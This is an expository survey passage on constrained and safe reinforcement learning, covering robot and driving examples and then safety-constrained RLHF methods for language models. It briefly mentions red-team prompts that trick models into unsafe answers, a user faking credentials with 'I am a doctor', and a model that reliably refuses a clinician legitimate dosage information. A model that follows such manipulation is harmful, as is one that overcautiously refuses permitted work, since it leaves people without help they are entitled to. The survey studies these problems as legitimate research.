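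A claim that an agent learns safely could mean any of these:

- a safe final policy: the policy at the end of learning meets the true limit in every context
- a bounded total violation: the excess cost, added up over all of learning, stays below a known amount
- safe deployments: with high probability, no policy that the agent ever runs has an expected cost above the limit

Suppose a car learns to drive past a school, where the limit on expected cost is 5 per trip. If its expected cost is 20 per trip for the first 100 trips and 5 from then on, its final policy is safe, but its total violation is 1,500. If its expected cost is 5.1 on every trip, its total violation after 1,000 trips is only 100, but its policy never becomes safe, and after 15,000 trips the total passes 1,500. To deploy only safe policies, the car has to start with one already known to be safe and switch to another only when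 it has good evidence that the new one is safe too.

Many proofs bound the net total, Σ(J_C(π_t) − d), where π_t is the policy in episode t. With a limit of d = 5, a trip with an expected cost of 0 cancels one with an expected cost of 10, so a car could exceed the limit on half its trips and have a total violation of zero. An average over contexts has the same weakness, but here the safe trips offset the dangerous ones over time. A stricter total adds up only the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit.

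### Learning the limit from noisy readings

In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) study an agent that doesn't know its safety limit. They require the expected total of a safety score to be at least a threshold α. To convert a cost limit into this form, a designer can give each step a score of 1 minus its cost. A total cost of at most 5 over 100 steps then becomes a total score of at least 95. Erring on the side of caution therefore means setting the threshold too high, rather than too low as with a cost limit.

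At every step, the agent sees a reward, a safety score and a noisy reading of the threshold. Zuo and He's algorithm, stochastic pessimistic-optimistic thresholding (SPOT), uses these readings as follows:

1. For each combination of state, action and step, it averages the threshold readings from a window of recent episodes.
2. The pessimistic version adds a margin for error to this average, and the optimistic version subtracts it.
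3. It updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier much as usual, with the estimated threshold in place of the true one.

The window of readings used for the estimate grows with experience. With γ = 0.5, it covers the latest half of all episodes, so old readings eventually drop out. But if the threshold changes after episode 10,000, some readings from before the change stay in the window until episode 20,000. The convergence theorem applies only when the threshold's average stays fixed.

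The margin, which never exceeds H, is

√(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ) / N)

N is the number of readings in the window for that combination of state, action and step. H is the number of steps per episode, T the number of episodes, m the number of constraints, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and δ the allowed probability of error. With H = 100, one constraint, 100 states, 10 actions, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 26. Reducing the margin to 5 then takes about 41,600 visits to one combination. Each combination can occur at most once per episode, so the agent would have to take the same action in the same state at the same step in 42% of all episodes.

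Rare contexts don't come close to this. If 1% of trips pass a school, 100,000 trips provide at most 1,000 readings for any combination there, and the margin is about 32. If the true threshold is 95, the optimistic version will use about 63, which allows a cost of 37 instead of 5. The pessimistic version will use about 127, which no policy can reach because the highest possible score is 100. Zuo and He's proof for the pessimistic version requires some policy to do better than the pessimistic threshold, so it doesn't apply here until the margin is below 5, which would take about 4.8 million trips.

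Much of this data is needed because every combination is estimated separately. A designer who knows that one threshold applies throughout a school street could pool the readings from all its states, actions and steps. Each trip would then provide up to 100 readings instead of one, although each reading would be less informative if their errors were correlated.

Zuo and He prove that the lost reward and the total violation over T episodes grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the rate for algorithms that know the threshold. Ignoring those factors, running 100 times as many episodes makes the bound on the total violation ten times as large and the bound on the average violation per episode a tenth as large. The theorem bounds the total violation only in the weaker sense of a net sum, where episodes with room to spare can offset violations in others. It doesn't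 show that the last policy, or any other single policy, meets the threshold.

The pessimistic version is meant to give up reward for safety, but its violation bound is nearly the same size as the other version's. In its bound on lost reward, one term is larger than the other version's by a factor of roughly √(SA/γ), or about 32 with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 1. Actual violations could still differ more than the bounds do, but the paper's main text has no experiments that measure them.

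SPOT also depends on getting threshold readings. This is realistic when an instrument or an authority reports the limit with some error, as when a camera reads speed signs or a grid operator publishes estimates of how much load a power line can carry. Readings are harder to get in Zuo and He's own examples of a car in a foreign country with different traffic laws and a new drug with an unknown safety threshold. A drug trial shows doctors how toxic a dose was, but not how much toxicity they should accept. People could supply the readings, since researchers already infer limits from human judgements, but averaging more readings would not remove an error they all shared.

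### What it costs to allow no violation

Even when the agent knows the limit, it needs more data to meet it exactly than to meet it approximately. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best:

| Requirement on the policy | Episodes needed, apart from constants and logarithms |
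|---|---|
| Expected cost at most d + ε | SAH³/ε² |
| Expected cost at most d | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

Here ζ is the Slater gap. With 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and ε = 5, the first formula gives 40 million episodes, and the second gives 16 billion if ζ = 5. The missing constants make these numbers poor forecasts, but their ratio, H²/ζ², shows how the number of extra episodes needed for strictness depends on the gap.

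The ratio comes from the safety margin the agent has to leave. The algorithm trains with a slightly lower limit, d − Δ, so that estimation errors don't make it exceed the real limit. One way to lower the best policy's safety cost by Δ is to replace it with the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. Each of those episodes may lose up to H in reward, so the average loss is at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this below ε/2, Liu and colleagues set Δ = ζε/(2H). When the limit and the Slater gap are both 5, the margin is 0.125, so the agent trains with a limit of 4.875. Its estimates must then be accurate to about 0.125 instead of about 5, and the amount of data grows with the inverse square of the required accuracy.

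A better algorithm couldn't avoid these extra episodes in general, because earlier work proved a lower bound of the same order. Allowing a small violation, however, reduces the number of episodes to the same order as for ordinary reinforcement learning without a constraint.

Contexts with tight limits tend to have small Slater gaps. Suppose the lowest achievable cost is 2 on the highway, where the limit is 15, and 4 on the school street, where the limit is 5. The gaps are then 13 and 1. If the car learns each context separately and everything else is equal, it needs 13², or 169, times as many school trips as highway trips to guarantee zero violation. If only one trip in twenty passes a school, the car has to make about twenty trips for each school trip it needs.

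Learning a policy that is allowed a small violation is also harder under a tight limit if "small" means a percentage of the limit. An excess of 10% is 1.5 on the highway but 0.5 on the school street, so the school street needs three times the precision, which takes nine times as many episodes.

The zero-violation guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies the algorithm ran during learning, from which the agent picks one at random for each new episode. Some early policies may have an expected cost well above d, in which case the mixture meets the limit only because others stay below it. The theorem therefore guarantees that the mixture meets the limit on average over this random choice, and it bounds the net violation during learning, but it doesn't guarantee that each policy the agent runs is safe. The designer also has to know the Slater gap in advance, since the algorithm uses it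 to set Δ.

### When rewards, costs and limits keep changing

All of these guarantees assume that the environment stays the same during learning. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) lets rewards, safety scores, transition probabilities and limits change between episodes. The agent knows the limit for each episode but has to learn the rest. The algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals so that outdated experience doesn't distort them. Choosing the interval requires an upper bound on how much the environment and the best policy will change in total.

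If some policy can meet the limit with a known margin to spare in every episode, the total violation over M episodes grows no faster than M^(2/3) in problems with few states. In larger problems, which Ding and Lavaei describe with linear features, the rate is M^(3/4). Halving the bound on average violation takes 8 times as many episodes at the first rate and 16 times as many at the second, compared with 4 times as many at SPOT's rate of √T. These are again net totals. Ding and Lavaei justify using them by citing energy and supply systems, where a surplus at one time can make up for a shortage at another, but in driving, a safe trip doesn't make up for hitting a child on a later one.

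The bounds also contain the cube root of the total change. If the total change grows in proportion to M, the bound becomes M^(2/3) × M^(1/3) = M, which no longer guarantees that the average violation shrinks. This happens with a car that alternates between highways and school streets, even if the roads stay the same, because its best policy changes on every trip and that counts as change. Restarting is better suited to slow drift, such as worn brakes or seasonal traffic. A car that can recognise the road type should take it as an input instead of treating every new road as a change in the environment.

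*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) also divides learning into blocks of episodes and uses only data from the current block. The block length is proportional to 1/√B, where B measures the total change in the environment, so four times as much change halves the block length. Zuo and He note that guarantees for changing environments depend on that change being bounded.

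Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that if rewards and costs can change arbitrarily, no learner can always keep its long-run average cost within the limit and also earn as much as the best fixed strategy that stays within the limit, chosen in hindsight.

A small example shows why. A delivery robot may have 100 contacts over 200 trips. On each of the first 100 trips, going fast earns 1 and causes one contact, while going slowly earns nothing and causes none. The remaining 100 trips could go in one of two ways:

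- Going fast earns nothing and causes no contacts. The best fixed strategy is to go fast on every trip, for a reward of 100.
- Going fast earns 2 and causes one contact. The best fixed strategy is to go fast half the time, for a reward of 50 + 100 = 150.

The first 100 trips give no information about which case the robot is in. To match the best strategy in the first case, it has to go fast on all of them. That uses up its allowed contacts, so in the second case it earns 100 instead of 150. If it saves some of its allowance, it earns less than the best strategy in the first case.

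The difficulty arises because early and late trips share one safety cost limit. If each trip has its own limit, the cost of early trips doesn't reduce what later trips are allowed, so the robot has no reason to stay further below the limit on early trips for the sake of later ones. This is why Pandit and colleagues could prove a guarantee for per-context limits that holds for any sequence of contexts.

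### Tuning a trained policy within the limit

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces provably lifetime safe reinforcement learning (PLS), a method that aims to keep deployments safe. PLS first trains a constrained decision transformer (CDT) on logged data, which puts nobody at risk. A CDT's actual cost often differs from its target cost, so PLS then searches for target reward and cost values that earn a high reward while keeping the actual cost within the limit.

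It starts with a setting that someone already knows to be safe. After each test, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the reward and cost of untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It tries a new setting only if

predicted cost + α × standard deviation ≤ limit, where α = √(2 ln(|Z| j² π² / (6Δ)))

|Z| is the number of candidate settings, j counts the tests so far, and Δ is the permitted probability that any test is ever unsafe. With 100 settings and Δ = 0.05, α is 4.0 for the first test and 5.0 for the tenth. If the limit is 20 and the predicted cost is 15, the first test can go ahead with a standard deviation of 1, since the upper estimate is 19, but not with 1.5, which raises it to 21.

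PLS first tests the settings with the most uncertain predictions among those likely to reveal more safe settings. Once this exploration stops being useful, it searches the safe settings for the highest reward. If the model's assumptions hold, every setting it tries is safe with probability at least 1 − Δ. Dejavu's deployment test has a similar aim, but PLS adjusts only two numbers and never retrains the network.

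Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six other offline methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with limits of 20 and 40. PLS was the only one whose final policy met the limit on every task. At a limit of 20, plain CDT exceeded it on two tasks, and on a third it used much less than the limit allowed. The table gives average cost as a multiple of the limit, with scaled reward in brackets:

| Task | CDT | PLS |
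|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 2.23 (0.47) | 0.77 (0.41) |
| Drone-Circle | 1.12 (0.60) | 0.90 (0.59) |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.12 (0.68) | 0.42 (0.83) |

The safety proof covers the search as well as the final policy, but the search still included a few unsafe settings. Wachi and colleagues say such failures happen because the guarantee is probabilistic and accurate Gaussian processes are hard to build. Each test also averaged only 20 episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, that average has a standard error of about 4.5, which is large next to a limit of 20.

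The experiments also depart from the proof, which determines which untested settings are safe using a constant L, the most that cost can change per unit of distance between two settings. Wachi and colleagues set L to zero in the experiments, following earlier work. Taken literally, their formula would then classify every setting as safe as soon as one was. The program presumably checks each setting's own upper estimate instead, so its safety depends on how well the Gaussian process fits.

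A designer with several contexts could run one search per context and use the same network for all of them. Fifty tests of 20 episodes each would take 1,000 trips past a school, which is feasible even if such trips are rare. Each search would need its own limit and safe starting setting, because a setting safe on the highway may not be safe beside the school.

### Starting with easy contexts or loose limits

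A trainer who controls the training contexts can also reduce violations by choosing the order in which the agent encounters those contexts, called a curriculum. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start with contexts in which the agent can easily stay safe and gradually move towards those it will face in use.

Their method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), was a response to curricula that consider only reward. In one of their mazes, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, the final goals are along the top, and a hazardous area lies in between. An earlier method, CURROT, moves the practice goals steadily towards the final ones, which places many of them inside the hazard. The agent then learns either to drive through it or to stay away from the goals. SCG moves the goals around the hazard in three phases:

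1. It favours contexts where the agent's cost is below the median of recent successful contexts, until that median falls below a cost threshold.
2. It favours contexts with above-median reward, until the median reward is high enough.
3. It moves towards the final contexts, keeping only those where the agent meets both the cost and the reward thresholds.

PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy throughout. Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in the maze and in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where a robot drives to a goal or pushes a box. SCG reached zero median cost and the highest median success rate in all three. Among the methods that reached both in a given task, SCG also had the lowest total violation during training, counting only cost above the limit. In the maze, two simpler safe curricula had similar or lower total violation, but their success varied between runs. Removing the first phase in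 the box-pushing task left several runs with unsafe policies.

The final policies reached the goal at zero cost in every context except some in the driving task where the goal was just beyond the hazard. The training constraint covered only the average cost, but because the limit was zero and costs can't be negative, meeting it already required zero cost in every context. With limits of 15 and 5, the average could be acceptable even if the policy exceeded the limit in some contexts. SCG also has no proven bound on violations during training, and it can take several rounds to find safe contexts if the starting ones are dangerous.

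A curriculum can instead keep the contexts the same and tighten the limit. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) compares this to training rescue workers in warm water, where they can stay for 15 minutes, before sending them into cold water, where they can stay for only three. Its method, the cost-limit curriculum (CLiC), allows violations of the final limit during training to get a better final policy.

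In a small grid, the agent has to cross five river squares to reach its goal and may enter at most five. With this limit from the beginning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both learned to stay at the start. When the limit started loose and gradually tightened to five, both learned to cross. In another grid, the agent may enter only one river square but can walk around the river. The agent learned the detour when trained with the final limit from the beginning, but when the limit tightened on a fixed schedule, it kept crossing the river and broke the final limit.

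Shperberg and colleagues therefore added a version that waits until the agent's reward and cost have settled before tightening the limit. If the cost settles above the current limit, it adds random noise to the agent's actions to help the agent find another route. With this version, the agent found the detour in the second grid.

They then tested CLiC with a simulated car on three crowded Safety Gym tasks, for 10 million steps each. The limit was loose for the first 95% of steps and strict for the rest. These are the ranges of improvement in final reward over training with the strict limit throughout:

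| How the limit tightens | With PPO-Lagrangian | With CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential schedule | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear schedule | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine schedule | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| When the agent has settled | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The largest percentages probably reflect how low PPO-Lagrangian's reward was without a curriculum. PPO-Lagrangian's final policies met the strict limit with and without CLiC. CPO's final policies violated it in both cases, so a curriculum doesn't make up for a training algorithm that enforces limits poorly.

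For CPO with a linear schedule, Shperberg and colleagues also bound the total cost during training. If the limit falls from 100 to 25 over 10,000 episodes, the main term is 10,000 × 62.5 = 625,000, compared with 250,000 for a constant limit of 25. The bound also adds CPO's usual error term for every episode. In practice, this term is so large that the bound is of little use as a safety guarantee. CLiC is best suited to simulators and training grounds, where only the final policy has to be safe. A designer could tighten each context's limit on its own schedule, but these experiments used a single limit for each task.

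### Limiting every single outcome

A policy that never exceeds its limit in expectation can still have many bad outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead limit the cost that actually occurs after each decision. They study contextual bandits, with drug doses as the main example. A doctor sees a patient's test results, chooses a dose and observes its benefit and toxicity. The toxicity C has to satisfy

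P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every patient, where τ is the toxicity limit and δ the permitted probability of exceeding it.

In their model, a larger dose raises both the average toxicity and its variability:

C = g(dose) × (c(x) + noise)

The known function g rises from 0 with no dose to 1 with a full dose, and c(x) is the average toxicity of a full dose for a patient with test results x. The algorithm learns c(x) from earlier patients and uses a cautiously high estimate ĉ(x). It then allows only doses with

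g(dose) × (ĉ(x) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where κ bounds the size of the noise. Among these, it picks the dose with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit. No dose is always safe, so the algorithm doesn't need a known safe treatment to start with.

Suppose τ = 1, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, so the noise term is about 1.5. The largest permitted value of g is 0.40 for a patient with ĉ(x) = 1 and 0.22 for a more sensitive patient with ĉ(x) = 3. A rule that limits only the expected toxicity would allow g to reach 1 and 0.33, respectively. At those values, if the estimates are correct and the noise is symmetric, toxicity would exceed the limit for half of such patients.

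In Dragazis and Pacchiano's tests with ten different limits, a rule based on expected cost exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, while their algorithm exceeded it in 0.02%. The rates for the expected-cost rule were presumably below half because the best dose is sometimes zero or already at its maximum. The reward their algorithm loses relative to the best policy under the same strict requirement grows no faster than k√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is the number of features that describe the patient. This comparison leaves out the reward lost to the strict requirement itself, which can be considerable when the noise is large.

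The permitted failure rate applies to each patient separately. With δ = 0.01, up to about 100 of 10,000 patients could exceed the limit. To have a 95% chance that none does, a designer could set δ = 0.05/10,000, which lowers the permitted value of g for the first patient from 0.40 to 0.29.

The guarantee holds for patients in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires knowing g, a bound on the noise, and the correct form of c(x). Dragazis and Pacchiano also used data from ageing batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the toxicity. But they fitted a linear model to half the data and treated it as the ground truth, so this test doesn't show whether real temperatures follow the model.

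In all these tests, the context changes the cost of an action while τ stays the same. The algorithm checks the condition separately for each patient, so the safety argument for each decision would still hold if a designer replaced τ with a limit τ(x) that the doctor knows before choosing the dose. However, one part of the bound on lost reward is proportional to 1/τ, so the contexts with the tightest limits would dominate it. The method also covers only single decisions. If today's dose affects how much toxicity the same patient can tolerate next week, the doctor has to plan over the whole treatment, and the guarantee no longer applies.

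## Context-dependent limits in language-model training

A chatbot can do more harm when answering questions about medication or explosives than about cake recipes. In the terms used for robots, the prompt x is the context and the response y is the action. A reward model R(x,y) scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model C(x,y) scores how harmful it is. Both are usually neural networks trained on human judgements.

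A language model produces a response one word fragment at a time, but the reward and cost normally arrive only when the response is complete, so a single exchange resembles a contextual bandit, with one decision per prompt. Training a language model on such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, because a model trained only on the scores tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly.

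### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost limit to this process. Annotators compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the two comparisons made annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but 62% when they gave one overall preference.

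The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the labels, much as PbCRL does for robots. A cost of 0 marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, so safe responses have negative costs.

Dai and colleagues first write the constraint for every response, as C(x,y) ≤ 0 for all prompts and all responses the model might give. They then replace it with a constraint on the average over prompts and responses:

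E[C(x,y)] ≤ −d

A larger d is stricter here, the reverse of the usual convention. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain why many researchers make this change: a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with a neural network. An average limit needs only one Lagrange multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, updates it by

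ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C

where α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of the cost model's output. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they attacked the model with hostile prompts and added the successful ones to the training data. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. The prompts and labels changed between rounds along with the constraint, so they probably account for part of this improvement.

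They also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than the multiplier on both measures.

### Safety compensation

A limit on average cost has the same weakness for prompts as for roads, and negative costs make it worse. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts, where the model's responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

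Because costs can be negative, a very cautious answer to one user can offset a dangerous answer to another in the average. If costs could not be negative, an average of 0 would require a cost of 0 on every prompt. A negative average also lowers the multiplier λ, which reduces the penalty on the dangerous answer in the next update. For example, if λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an average cost of −2.5 lowers λ to 0.78.

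Peng and colleagues tested this on prompts chosen so that Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero before any safety training. Nearly half of its responses were still unsafe. Limiting the average cost during training did little to fix this, because the model already satisfied the constraint. In their training logs, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with only a few under their own method.

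That method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), penalises only positive costs. It maximises

E[R(x,y) − λ max(0, C(x,y))]

along with the usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model. In the example, the penalised costs are 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so λ rises. The program also treats safe and unsafe responses differently when it updates the model. For safe ones it raises only the reward, so it has no reason to make a harmless answer still more cautious. For unsafe ones it weighs reward against cost.

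SCARED and RePO both penalise only cost above the limit, but SCARED applies the penalty to the expected cost of an episode, while RePO applies it to each response. RePO therefore constrains the average of max(0, C), which is never negative and is zero only if every response is safe. No policy can satisfy this constraint strictly, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem on zero duality gap no longer applies. RePO's λ is a penalty weight that can only grow, up to a cap, rather than a true Lagrange multiplier.

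Because of the cap, the reward for a response only slightly over the limit may still outweigh its penalty. Ordinary language models also give every possible text a nonzero probability, so training cannot rule out unsafe responses entirely. Peng and colleagues therefore aim for safety on nearly all prompts.

The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on preference comparisons, first for helpfulness and then for safety. They used Alpaca-7B and a version of Llama 3.2-3B that had already been trained on examples of following instructions.

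| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
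| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost well below zero, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO cut that to 9% without losing helpfulness. The cost model that scored these responses had also guided the training, so the GPT-4o column is a useful check. RePO had the same advantage on that column's different and mostly harder prompts, but more than a quarter of its responses were unsafe.

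The comparison between RePO and Safe RLHF does not quite isolate the effect of the new penalty, though Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of the penalty alone. Their Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was a published model that they did not train, and on Llama they used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF.

### Being more certain about the average

Training only estimates the average cost, so a model may appear to meet its limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF. Like Safe RLHF, this method limits the average cost, but it also limits the probability of releasing a model whose true average exceeds the limit.

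The method sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest with a margin for error added to the cost. The finished model then answers the m reserved prompts. It passes if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, τ is the limit, and t depends on the permitted probability of error. If the model fails, the program reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

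With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and a permitted error of 10%, the margin is about 0.2. A model with an average cost of −0.3 would therefore pass at a limit of 0, even though 49% of its responses would be unsafe if its costs were normally distributed. The test gives strong evidence about the average cost, but the average may be the wrong quantity to test.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this result would rule out a true failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. However, the trials drew their prompts by resampling the same data, so they were not fully independent. In a separate run with Llama 3.2-3B, with one trial at each limit, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12.

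GPT-4 also compared the two methods' Llama models on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with the rest tied. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30.

Chittepu and colleagues assume that users' prompts resemble those in the test, so a rise in hostile prompts could push the average safety cost over the limit.

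HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. These comparisons don't fix the zero of the cost scale, so they can't determine a limit on their own, and the zero could even differ from prompt to prompt. A limit on the average cost would then be off by one unknown amount, while a limit on each prompt would be off by a separate unknown amount for every prompt.

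### A fixed penalty and absolute labels

CS-RLHF instead learns costs from labels alone. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can outweigh the labels in training. Six responses to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six labels. If all six are harmless, the comparisons still raise the cost of the least harmless one, sometimes above zero, where it counts as unsafe. Their cost model trains on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe and gives each response a score between 0 and 1.

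They also replace the multiplier with a fixed weight λ and maximise

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d)

where J_R is the average reward and J_C the average cost. This looks like RePO's objective, but the order of operations is different. RePO removes the negative costs and then averages, while CS-RLHF averages first. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of 0, CS-RLHF would apply no penalty at all. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average and not for each response.

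Scores between 0 and 1 limit how much a harmless response can offset a harmful one. With a limit of 0.1, nine responses that score 0 can still offset one that scores 1. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the limit is roughly the share of responses that may be unsafe, which is much easier to explain to a regulator than an average cost of −4.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under this objective with a fixed weight λ exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. With R_max = 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 through this bound requires λ = 100. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R_max. A fixed λ is also the linear penalty that resilient learning applies to loosening a limit, so the policy exceeds the limit wherever one more unit of cost adds more than λ in reward.

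In the CS-RLHF paper's tests, human judges compared CS-RLHF's responses to 1,172 prompts with Safe RLHF's. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. On 120 new prompts designed to trick the model into unsafe answers, CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's responses safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Using that cost model as the judge favours CS-RLHF, which was trained on it.

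Of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, the new cost model marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. Safe RLHF's own cost model marked only 94 as safe, and experts agreed on 86. About nine in ten of each model's safe labels were correct, but Safe RLHF's model missed most of the safe responses. According to Pandit and colleagues, that model is sensitive to alarming words. For example, it scored a harmless reply about a novel as unsafe because the reply mentioned picking a lock.

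These figures are hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which Safe RLHF's cost model classified 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. The prompts differed, but the gap is so large that the two groups may also have used the cost model differently.

### Changing the penalty without retraining

All these methods build the limit into the model during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the limit while it answers. In the simplest version of the paper's method, LARA, the model writes 20 responses to each prompt and a program picks the one with the highest R − λC.

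To find λ, the program collects 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. For any candidate λ, it weights each response by exp((R − λC)/β), where β controls how strongly the scores affect the weights, and calculates the resulting average cost. A higher λ can only lower this average, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit. The program repeats the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which takes about two minutes, and uses a cautiously high estimate of λ.

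For Llama 3.2-3B, the results were:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | – |

The average cost met every limit that the model could reach. λ rose sharply as the limit approached the lowest achievable cost. Choosing among the model's responses could not meet a limit of −5, because even the safest responses had a higher cost.

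LARA limits only the average cost, so safety compensation remains possible. Chittepu and colleagues say the calibrated λ has this exact meaning only when the program chooses among whole responses. If it steers the model word by word, λ is a rule of thumb. Their related 2026 paper, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrains the whole distribution of costs, because an average can miss rare but severe failures.

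Picking the best of 20 responses gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, as scored by separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF was still better overall. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, raising λ from 0 to 2 made almost no difference to either rating. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. Alternatively, λ may mainly change features that affect the cost models' scores but that a general reader doesn't notice.

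With LARA, giving different contexts different limits takes little extra work. A company could calibrate one λ for a hospital's assistant and another for a homework helper, both running the same model. It would need a sample of prompts from each, and someone would still have to choose the limits. Chittepu and colleagues chose limits that reflect what each model could achieve, as with the robots. They used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B because Llama's starting cost was already low and Qwen's was not.

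### A clinician and a child

Even a method that made every response safe would not determine what "safe" should mean for each user. Suppose a clinician and a ten-year-old both ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The clinician may need the toxic dose to treat an overdose, while the child should probably get a warning and the number of a poison helpline. If the model receives the same words from both, it has to give both the same kind of answer, and that answer has to meet the stricter limit.

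If the prompt includes who is asking, a designer can make either the limit or the cost depend on the user. Suppose the full answer has a cost of 2, and the limit is 3 for the clinician and 0 for the child. Subtracting each limit from the cost gives −1 for the clinician and 2 for the child, so a limit of 0 on the result allows the answer only for the clinician. RePO's limit of 0 on every prompt could therefore enforce different limits for different users, as long as the cost model was trained on labels that take the user into account.

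CS-RLHF's safety labels deliberately do not depend on the user's purpose. Its annotators marked any response that could help someone do harm as unsafe, and Pandit and colleagues leave judgements that depend on intent to future work. Under such labels, a response that states a toxic dose might be unsafe no matter who asks. If so, the better the training enforced the limit, the more reliably the model would refuse a clinician who needed that information.

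The information about the user also has to come from a source the user can't fake, such as a hospital's login system, since a child can type "I am a doctor".

### Written safety configurations

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) lets organisations describe in words what a model may write. The description, called a safety config, goes into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. One example, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks.

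Only authorised people at the organisation can propose a config, and the model provider reviews it and may change it. Ordinary users get the model with the config already in place. As a result, neither the model nor the people who might gain from a looser limit can set it.

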